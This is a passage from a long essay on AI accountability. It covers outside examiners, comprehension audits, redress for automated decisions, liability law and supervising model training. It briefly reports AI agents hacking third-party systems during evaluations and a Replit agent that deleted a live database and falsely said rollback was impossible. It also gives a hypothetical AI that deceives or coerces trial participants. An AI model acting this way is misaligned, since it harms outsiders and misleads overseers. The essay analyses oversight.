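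**Accountability.** Developers did much of the investigating themselves. Anthropic assessed its own models and was willing to call their behaviour misaligned, which counts in its favour, but it also chose which questions to ask. METR, an outside organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident, examining the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

*METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile but detailed commentary, reports that the investigation was carried out under restrictive conditions. METR worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact the report. By agreement, METR didn't examine how far the compromise extended, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. For its first two visits, METR had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It received the full set on the third visit.

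A sample chosen this way can't support the same inferences as a random one. If a search turns up 285 suspicious transcripts, studying them shows how the agents behaved in the intrusions OpenAI already knew how to look for, but not how many others the search missed. The full set solved that problem in principle, but gave METR much more to read. METR relied partly on an OpenAI model to analyse the records, although that model had taken part in the incident. It acknowledged that its methods weren't robust to deception by the model.

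By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission is the only examiner that can impose penalties, but some lawyers argue that the exemption for research puts the tests, and therefore these incidents, outside its authority.

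**Redress.** To seek redress for an intrusion, an organisation needs to know that it happened and what the model reached, copied or changed. The developer holds the best record of where its model went. In the Hugging Face case, the extent of the compromise was outside the remit of METR's investigation. A fine from the Commission wouldn't compensate anyone whose systems a model had entered.

The malicious package raises a further problem, because anyone can download software from a public repository. The developer may have to work out who downloaded the package before it can warn or compensate anybody, whereas there is one obvious party to notify when a model enters one company's server.

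The disclosures did prompt people to look for more cases. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them. The disclosures also strengthened the argument for embedded examiners. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually test a model shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose well before that, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, and that an examiner can't judge procedures by testing a model from outside.

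This is a good argument against relying on tests just before release, but it doesn't show that an embedded examiner would have prevented the intrusions, because that depends on the examiner's task. An examiner checking the set-up of security tests might well have found the open connection, but one reviewing alignment evaluations, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI, would not have been checking that set-up.

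### Levels of assurance

"Embedded" can therefore mean very different amounts of scrutiny. In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at AAL-4 they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

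In Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the scale, outside auditors at AAL-2 and above have deep access for months. They examine governance, security and risk management as well as the models, and they may interview staff about how things work in practice. Transluce's six weeks are too short for that. Apollo's four months may be long enough, but its assessment covers one family of risks and leaves out most of the company's governance. METR's continuing access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, but a level describes what an auditor has checked as well as what it was allowed to see.

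The scale also shows that more access doesn't automatically mean more assurance. Suppose a developer gives an auditor every document it has, but some are misleading. At the lower levels, the auditor mostly relies on the documents. For high assurance, she has to test them herself, for instance by comparing a declared training run with independent records of computer use.

### An oral exam for AI developers

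Even an auditor with complete records may find that nobody at the company can explain them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. "Leading" here means that the model does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. That person may understand the work well or hardly at all. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

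Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test how well people understand the work they are responsible for. Auditors follow a developer's research and pick a contribution, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. They may pick it at random, because it is important, or because nobody seems to have reviewed it closely. They study the code and records before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice to leave little time to cram.

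The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The researchers explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors may also use AI tools, but have to understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves.

For each important aspect of the work, someone in the group must be able to answer the auditors' questions, so no one has to know a large project in full. The group needs a thorough grasp of the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind it, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The auditors look for understanding that the group had when it approved the work, so learning the answers just before the audit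 doesn't count.

The group can pass, pass on condition that it fills a less critical gap, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then pause dependent releases, even those for internal use, until the group has caught up. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected systems. A group can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal.

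If the halt worked as designed, it would connect accountability to intervention, because a judgement about how people worked would stop a particular system from going into use. But the company's own research and engineering leaders would enforce it, and the auditors could only monitor whether they did. A manager facing a rival's launch would have a strong reason to accept inadequate answers from the group.

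All of this is still a proposal. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced include no test of human understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a trial in which failure wouldn't oblige the company to stop anything. They acknowledge that nobody has tried their grading rules in practice. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, and cite research by Mosier and colleagues, but that group's experiment with pilots offers little support for this.

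The case for trying the audits rests partly on measurements of code review in open-source AI projects. Besides the fall in comments per line of code, Bodkin and colleagues found a wide gap in review between ordinary contributors and 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of the bulk accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% later. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to 40%. Of the bulk changes that people did review, only 3% to 7% had detailed comments, compared with 20% to 26% of other contributors' changes.

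Evidence about AI-written changes specifically is weaker. People reviewed them less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Researchers could detect AI use in 17% of changes by the end of the period. The true share was probably higher, so some of the changes counted as human were presumably AI-written too. Frontier developers also work differently from open-source projects, so these measurements can't show how much understanding their staff have lost, but they are a reason to test it.

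### Consent, staff and lost understanding

Gyges (2026), the strongest critic of Anthropic's arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Financial auditors would have to recuse themselves over some ties of this kind. Gyges also suggests that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

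METR's published work doesn't support that last suspicion. METR has faulted Anthropic's evidence, disputed its wording and reported that the company plausibly crossed a warning threshold, even though it depends on Anthropic for access. But METR's authority is still revocable. Anthropic could end that access after a critical report, and the only certain consequence would be damage to Anthropic's reputation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

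A legal duty to admit examiners would remove much of this dependence, and Anthropic has called for governments to impose one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments license private regulators and require developers to submit to them. If the licensing authority also assigned the examiner and a common fund paid for the work, a developer could no longer reward a lenient examiner with another contract. Until then, embedded examiners are the best available way to find out what developers are doing, though they have little power to make them stop.

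A law wouldn't produce qualified people, though. Examiners need much the same skills as the developers' own researchers, so examining organizations have to compete with developers for staff. METR advertised a digital forensics post at between $402,048 and $578,583 a year, according to Ottenheimer. Six people, however able, can inspect only a little of what a frontier company does. Bodkin and colleagues add that the market has few evaluators and few developers, so an evaluator that offends one developer may lose a large part of its work.

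Examiners with deep access also become targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key and used it to run up charges on public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and has since spent more on security. An examiner that held several developers' secrets would need to protect them about as well as the developers do, which costs money and makes it harder for small organisations to enter the field.

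More money and better laws could ease these problems over time. The loss of understanding inside the developers may be harder to reverse, because it makes access less useful. An examiner with an employee's access can ask the person who approved a change why it is safe. If that person approved it because an AI system had checked it, the examiner will have to work out the answer alone or ask another AI system.

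## Appeals, liability and harm that cannot be repaired

An examiner who finds a fault at an AI company may protect its future customers, but people already hurt need someone to reverse the decision, repair the damage or pay for it. Redress depends on whether they get through a series of steps, and whether anyone can still repair the harm by then.

### From harm to repair

The person has to learn of the decision, complain, get a hearing, win, and receive a remedy that repairs the harm. If each chance is the share of people who complete a step after completing the one before, then the share of harms repaired is

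P(learns) × P(complains) × P(gets a hearing) × P(wins) × P(remedy repairs the harm).

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts 1,000 people's payments. Half of them notice, and a tenth of those complain. The agency hears every complaint, upholds 80% of them and fully repays 90% of the winners. Leaving out the hearing, whose chance here is 1, this gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6%.

So 36 of the 1,000 people get their money back, although the appeals desk ruled for 40 of the 50 who complained. If every complainant won, the share repaid would rise from 3.6% to 4.5%, whereas if twice as many people complained and the same proportion won, it would rise to 7.2%.

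People drop out early because, as the EDPS points out, they may not know an automated system decided their case, or because the sum at stake is too small to justify a day spent disputing it.

The share of mistakes that are repaired doesn't have to fall as their number rises, because each new mistake affects someone who has a reason to report it. But complaints need staff to hear them, and a team that can hear 50 a month will build up a backlog if it receives 100. Even if AI systems help prepare the files, someone with authority still has to decide each case.

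The agency could repair far more cases by treating a successful complaint as evidence that other payments may be wrong too. If it found out why one payment was wrong and ran the corrected calculation for all its claimants, it could repair all 1,000 cases after a single complaint, including those of people who never noticed the error. An appeals desk that settles one file at a time has no reason to do this, so a forum with power over the agency may have to insist on it.

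### Appeals against refused medical care

Some of the best figures on how often people appeal come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare cover. The insurers require advance approval for some treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

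Multiplying the two percentages, about 9.3% of refusals ended in a reversal, or roughly 380,000. Some 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

Nobody knows how many of those 3.6 million were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80.7% can't simply be applied to the rest. But even if only one in five of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be about 730,000 mistakes, nearly twice as many as were reversed on appeal. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked a document. A patient who wins may also have waited weeks for treatment, and the reversal can't undo that delay. The figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't.

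KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025, but only from the largest insurers. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed non-urgent refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% isn't comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because it covers fewer insurers and KFF weighted it differently. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many people appealed, so a reader can't tell whether the 67% reflects many appeals or few.

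The gap between the programmes may be partly due to automatic outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no automatic review at this stage. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider their refusals more carefully the first time. Other differences between the programmes could also explain the gap. But even if automatic review doesn't change how insurers behave, it is attractive because it removes a point at which tired or ill people give up.

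### Winning without getting the remedy

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, first within the platform and then before a certified outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions internally in two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a reversal rate of 39% among very large platforms for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million out of 45.3 million complaints. The platforms supplied these numbers themselves. Still, no court could handle a hundredth of this volume, and restoring a post takes a platform little effort.

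Outside bodies handle far fewer cases and often can't get their decisions carried out. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre saw the disputed content in roughly 2,900 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,400 or so, the platform didn't send the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Including these defaults, users won about 88% of cases.

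Many of them probably got nothing for it. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have complied. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, which led to more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The centre received the content it needed in fewer than 150, and frustrated users write to the centre every week. The process can work well when a platform cooperates. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude, and Facebook's owner, Meta, restored it the following March.

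A second dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, has measured how often a win leads to a remedy. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but these figures do not show it in a favourable light.

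Few harms may therefore be repaired even when the reversal rate is high. Few people may appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, or the losing side may ignore the result. A platform that never sends the evidence loses by default, which can raise the reversal rate, but it can still leave the account suspended.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made automated errors on a mass scale, and the government disregarded appeals that people won. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights and automatically issued debt notices (The New Daily, 2023).

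Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed benefits. In fact she earned nothing in those months and owed nothing. The calculation needed no AI, and anyone who looked at her payslips could have seen the mistake.

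In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that the method was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times reports that the tribunal rejected debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted them in 114. The department could have appealed against the adverse rulings, but an appeal would have made them public. It did not appeal, and it continued to average other people's incomes.

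The scheme wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people, or about 880 for every such ruling. The manager of the department's appeals branch later testified that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other duties, but a handful of rulings that the whole scheme was unlawful should have been easy to notice.

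Australia's forums did no better. APRA (2024), the country's financial supervisor, quotes the finding of the Royal Commission into the scheme that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal had not hindered it.

Large-scale redress began when lawyers filed a class action in November 2019. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the lawyers reopened the case and won a further A$475 million. The court approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's first ruling.

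People also had to register to claim the further compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme did so, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Not all 450,000 were necessarily eligible, so this isn't an exact take-up rate. Some people had gone without food, and some had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, harms that no settlement can repair.

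The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's important rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention, so that one person's appeal could help others. Officials, it said, should stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. This pause matters most for people with no savings, who may suffer lasting harm long before they can win their dispute.

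### Rights to contest a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

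The word "solely" leaves room for the rubber-stamping that Green describes. European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement, but the phone customer would have to find out how little time the employee spent on her file. Weak intervention can therefore deprive people of a right to redress.

The Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the article's basic form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among member states dropped the change.

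The AI Act adds a right to complain and a right to an explanation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but doesn't have to give the complainant a remedy, so Article 85 does more for accountability than for redress. Several countries hadn't yet appointed the required authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

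Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human took part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. But an explanation only helps someone decide whether to complain and doesn't reverse the decision.

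Both articles belong to a part of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026. But like the oversight requirement, the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and the courts may have to decide whether that is right.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers physical harm and property damage caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

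The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither the phone customer nor a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software could claim under it. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over a wider range of harms by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

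The United States has no general equivalent, but some states have acted. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in a way that discriminates. Someone who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state and may later sue for damages. The duty to notify matters because rejected applicants rarely learn how an employer reached its decision.

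### Advice on getting a different answer

Machine learning researchers use "algorithmic recourse" for something quite different from redress. Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), define recourse as a person's ability to get a different result from a fixed model by changing things within their control. If x describes the person, f is the model and a is a set of changes, the software looks for

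the a with the lowest cost(a), such that f(x + a) = "approve" and a is feasible.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking twice their income minus three times their debt, both in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and debts of £15,000 scores 80 − 45 = 35. She could get the loan by earning £7,500 more or by paying off £5,000 of debt. The software would recommend whichever change it rates as easier for her. It wouldn't recommend changes she can't make, such as becoming younger.

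This advice is useful and easy to give to millions of people. A lender can also use the method to find applicants who have no feasible way to qualify, which may suggest the model is unfair. But the advice can fail if the lender updates the model while she is saving. It can also fail because one change causes others, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). For instance, taking a better-paid job may reset her years with her current employer, which a more complicated model might count against her.

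More importantly, algorithmic recourse assumes that the decision was correct. If the £15,000 of debt on her record belongs to another woman with the same name, she needs someone to correct the error, but the software will advise her to pay off £5,000 that she doesn't owe.

### Why a hearing can matter even if it changes nothing

People may care about being heard as well as about the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students do a task for which the experimenter set the target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

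The law sometimes recognises an interest of this kind. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered two Chicago pupils whose schools had suspended them without a hearing. It held that they were entitled to nominal damages of up to one dollar for the lack of a hearing, even if the suspensions were justified and a hearing would not have changed the outcome.

The argument is that anyone with the power to take away a person's home or income owes that person a chance to answer and a reason for the decision, because people are more than sources of data about themselves. On this view, a benefits system that gave claimants no hearing would treat them badly even if it were extremely accurate, much as a judge who convicted only guilty people would still treat them badly by never letting them speak.

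If people feel better after speaking even when it can't affect the result, a company can use hearings to calm them down and carry on as before. The students' reaction is evidence that hearings satisfy people, not that hearings treat them with respect. A hearing can do the latter only if the person conducting it is able to change the result. Hearings also cost money that an agency could spend on preventing mistakes, so they are easier to justify for the loss of a home than for a deleted comment.

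### Undoing what an agent did

Software can reverse some of the harm that AI agents cause, so that harm needs no hearing. In an early large-scale example, the exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 crash. *GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) proposes building this ability into the systems that run AI agents. A user looks at the result of an action and undoes it if it is wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand.

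One way to make an agent's work reversible is to record how to undo each action before the agent takes it. If the agent is about to add a calendar entry, the software records an instruction to delete it. If the agent is about to change an address, the software saves the old one. To undo a whole job, the software reverses the actions one by one, starting with the most recent. If an action can't be reversed, the system can restrict the agent's access instead.

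Rollback can repair thousands of errors almost as quickly as an agent makes them, because nobody has to file a complaint or settle who was right. But someone still has to notice the problem, the agent must not be able to alter or delete the records, and people have to know that rollback is available. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin recounted how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

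The longer people wait to correct a mistake, the more later work depends on it. Suppose an agent corrupts 400 customers' addresses at nine in the morning and an employee notices at three. By then, 30 other customers have moved house and updated their details. If she restores the whole database from the morning's copy, she loses those 30 updates. Reversing only the agent's 400 changes keeps them, but it can't undo any parcels or bills that other programs have already sent to the wrong addresses.

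Rollback can also undo only the changes made inside the system that recorded them, so it can't recover money that a thief has withdrawn or pay the phone customer for work she lost while nobody could reach her.

### Liability or rules in advance

When nobody can reverse a harm, liability law can make the person responsible compensate the victim. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. Regulators can instead set safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four conditions that determine which works better.

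Companies usually understand their risks better than regulators do, which is a reason to make them pay for harm and let them choose the precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than most officials do, and the phone company is well placed to compare the cost of checking addresses with the cost of wrongful cancellations. But developers have less of an advantage on the gravest risks from advanced AI, which they don't understand well themselves. A government may also know things that they don't, such as which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest.

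If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, that is a reason to set rules in advance rather than rely on liability afterwards. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a $50 million precaution would lower the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to it, and it has no financial reason to buy it. Companies can usually pay in full for everyday mistakes, such as a wrong bill.

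Shavell's next condition is the chance that the responsible party will not be sued. In the benefits example, only 3.6% of victims recovered their losses, so such an organisation pays for a small fraction of the harm it does. Courts could in theory restore the incentive to avoid harm by multiplying damages by 1/0.036, or about 28. Harm from AI is often spread thinly over many people, slow to appear or hard to trace to a source, and each of these favours rules set in advance.

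The last condition is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because courts become involved only after harm occurs, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. Inspecting all of the thousands of businesses that use AI for low-risk tasks would be wasteful. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and inspecting them would cost little compared with the harm they could do.

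Shavell concluded that neither liability nor rules set in advance are enough alone, and that societies sensibly use both. For advanced AI, the conditions suggest liability for common, limited and traceable harms, and rules set in advance for rare and enormous ones. Most systems can cause both kinds of harm, so many companies would be subject to liability as well as rules.

### When nobody can pay or sue

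Even a willing court may be unable to trace the cause of a harm. Suppose a criminal uses an openly downloadable model to write software that shuts down a hospital, then deletes the evidence. Five developers offer models that could have written the software. The hospital can't show which model the criminal used, or that its developer's carelessness made a difference, since the other four models would also have worked.

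Courts have occasionally worked around this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had developed cancer sued the makers of a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't identify which of some 200 companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. That was reasonable because the companies had sold the same drug. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful developer pay for a careless one's mistakes.

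Liability fails completely if an AI catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the courts, because no one could then win a judgment. A developer's managers have some reason to be careful, since they could die too. But they and their investors receive much of the profit from taking the risk, while everyone else shares the danger, so they may be far less careful than the public would want.

### Weil's proposal

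The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has the most developed reply to these problems. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the premise that some disasters are uninsurable, meaning that no court could make anyone pay for them afterwards. Weil proposes making defendants pay for the risk of such disasters earlier, through punitive damages (money beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases that came close to something worse.

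In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Their medical bills may be modest, but the incident shows that the developer released a system that would harm people to complete its task. A more capable system with the same fault might have done something irreparable. The court would therefore make the developer pay damages for that risk as well as for the illness.

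If a release has a chance q of causing an uninsurable loss H, and a chance m of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, the extra damages for each such accident should be

q × H / m.

A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million. If one release in 50 leads to a revealing accident, the extra damages come to 50 times that, or $5 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the extra damages come to $500 billion, which few companies could pay.

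Weil's other main measure is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. This would make more money available to victims. It could also make developers safer, because an insurer that may have to pay out billions has a reason to inspect them, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse cover if the danger is too great.

American law would make the damages hard to award. Courts usually award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would impose them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the clinical trial's victims lost $2 million, that guideline would allow less than $20 million in punitive damages, far below $5 billion.

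A court would also have to estimate q, the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by factors of a thousand or more, and the award would vary by the same factor. A defender of the extra damages can reply that awarding none in effect sets q at zero, which is surely wrong too. That is a good reason to award something, but it doesn't help a jury choose between $5 million and $5 billion.

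The scheme also depends on smaller accidents to give warning of larger ones. Some dangers may give no such warning, particularly if a capable system behaves well until it can do serious damage. Developers might also hide near misses to avoid huge penalties, when an open report could have helped everyone avoid the next one. A duty to report incidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them, would reduce concealment but not eliminate it.

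Insurance is more practical, though insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are few here. They also limit what they will cover. The United States requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps the industry's total liability for an accident. An AI policy with a $20 billion limit would give neither the insurer nor the developer a financial reason to worry about a further trillion dollars of damage. The main advantage of requiring insurance before a model is released is that the insurer does some of a regulator's work while the harm can still be prevented.

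## Supervising the training of models stronger than their supervisors

An insurer or regulator can examine a model before its release, but the developer can act earlier, by rewarding the behaviour it wants during training. Human judgement has an unusually direct effect at this stage because it changes the model itself. However, a model may learn to do work that the people judging it can't assess.

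### How human judgement enters training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train the phone company's agent this way, the developer would have a model handle the same customer's file twice and ask a person which attempt was better. After thousands of such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each attempt a score, and typically predicts that a person will prefer attempt A to attempt B with probability

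1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of two points means 88%. The agent then handles many more files, the reward model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the agent's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

People therefore don't have to score everything themselves, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. If staff compare 50,000 pairs and the reward model scores 10 million attempts, there are 200 automated scores for each human comparison. This handles volume well but also multiplies mistakes. If staff tend to prefer confident replies, the reward model will probably favour confidence in all 10 million attempts.

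The method also assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Most people can tell whether a meal tastes good without being able to cook it. But judging by results can reward a bad process, and would have given full marks to the laboratory agent that used one fruit fly's data to represent the whole group.

### Why training resembles accountability

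Training resembles accountability more than intervention. A person who compares a model's two attempts at a practice file judges a sample of its conduct, and her judgement affects its later conduct, much as a regulator inspects some of a company's files and then fines it. She isn't stopping anything, because no customer's account depends on either attempt.

The comparison is weaker for consequences, where a developer has more power over a model than a regulator has over a company. A fine deters only if somebody in the company expects it and minds paying, and a company may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Training changes the agent's parameters whether or not the agent can foresee its score or cares about it, and the developer can deploy the changed version everywhere at once.

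Deterrence, though, has the advantage of influencing behavior even in cases nobody checks, because a company that doesn't know which files the inspector will open has a reason to keep all of them in order. Training, by contrast, strengthens whatever habits produced good scores on the cases that someone scored, and several different habits may have produced those scores.

For example, if reviewers reward the agent for comparing addresses before it cancels an account, it may learn to make sure it has the right customer. But it may only learn to compare addresses, which won't help when two people with the same name live in one building. Or it may learn to compare them only in files that resemble its training files. These habits get the same scores until a case comes up where they lead to different actions, so the reviewers are relying on the good behaviour to carry over to cases that nobody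 scored.

### Building a better judge from weaker ones

A person who can't judge a piece of work alone may be able to with help from models she has already trained. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people first train agents on tasks simple enough to judge directly. Those agents then help people judge the next, more capable agent. For example, to score a plan for a new bus network, a person might have one agent check the timetable against the number of buses and another check the costs.

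*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which builds up answers in a similar way. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round.

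Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program broke up the questions in place of a person, so the experiment can't show whether people could break up real problems.

Mistakes in the smaller answers also add up. If a verdict needs 20 of these answers and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. At 95% each, this falls to 36%. Even accurate helpers may not be trustworthy, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that to prevent deception, people would need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent.

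### Weak-to-strong training

Another possibility is that a strong model can learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model labels examples and researchers train a more capable model on those labels. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future system that outperforms them. Because the researchers know the correct answers, they can measure how much the student gains:

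performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

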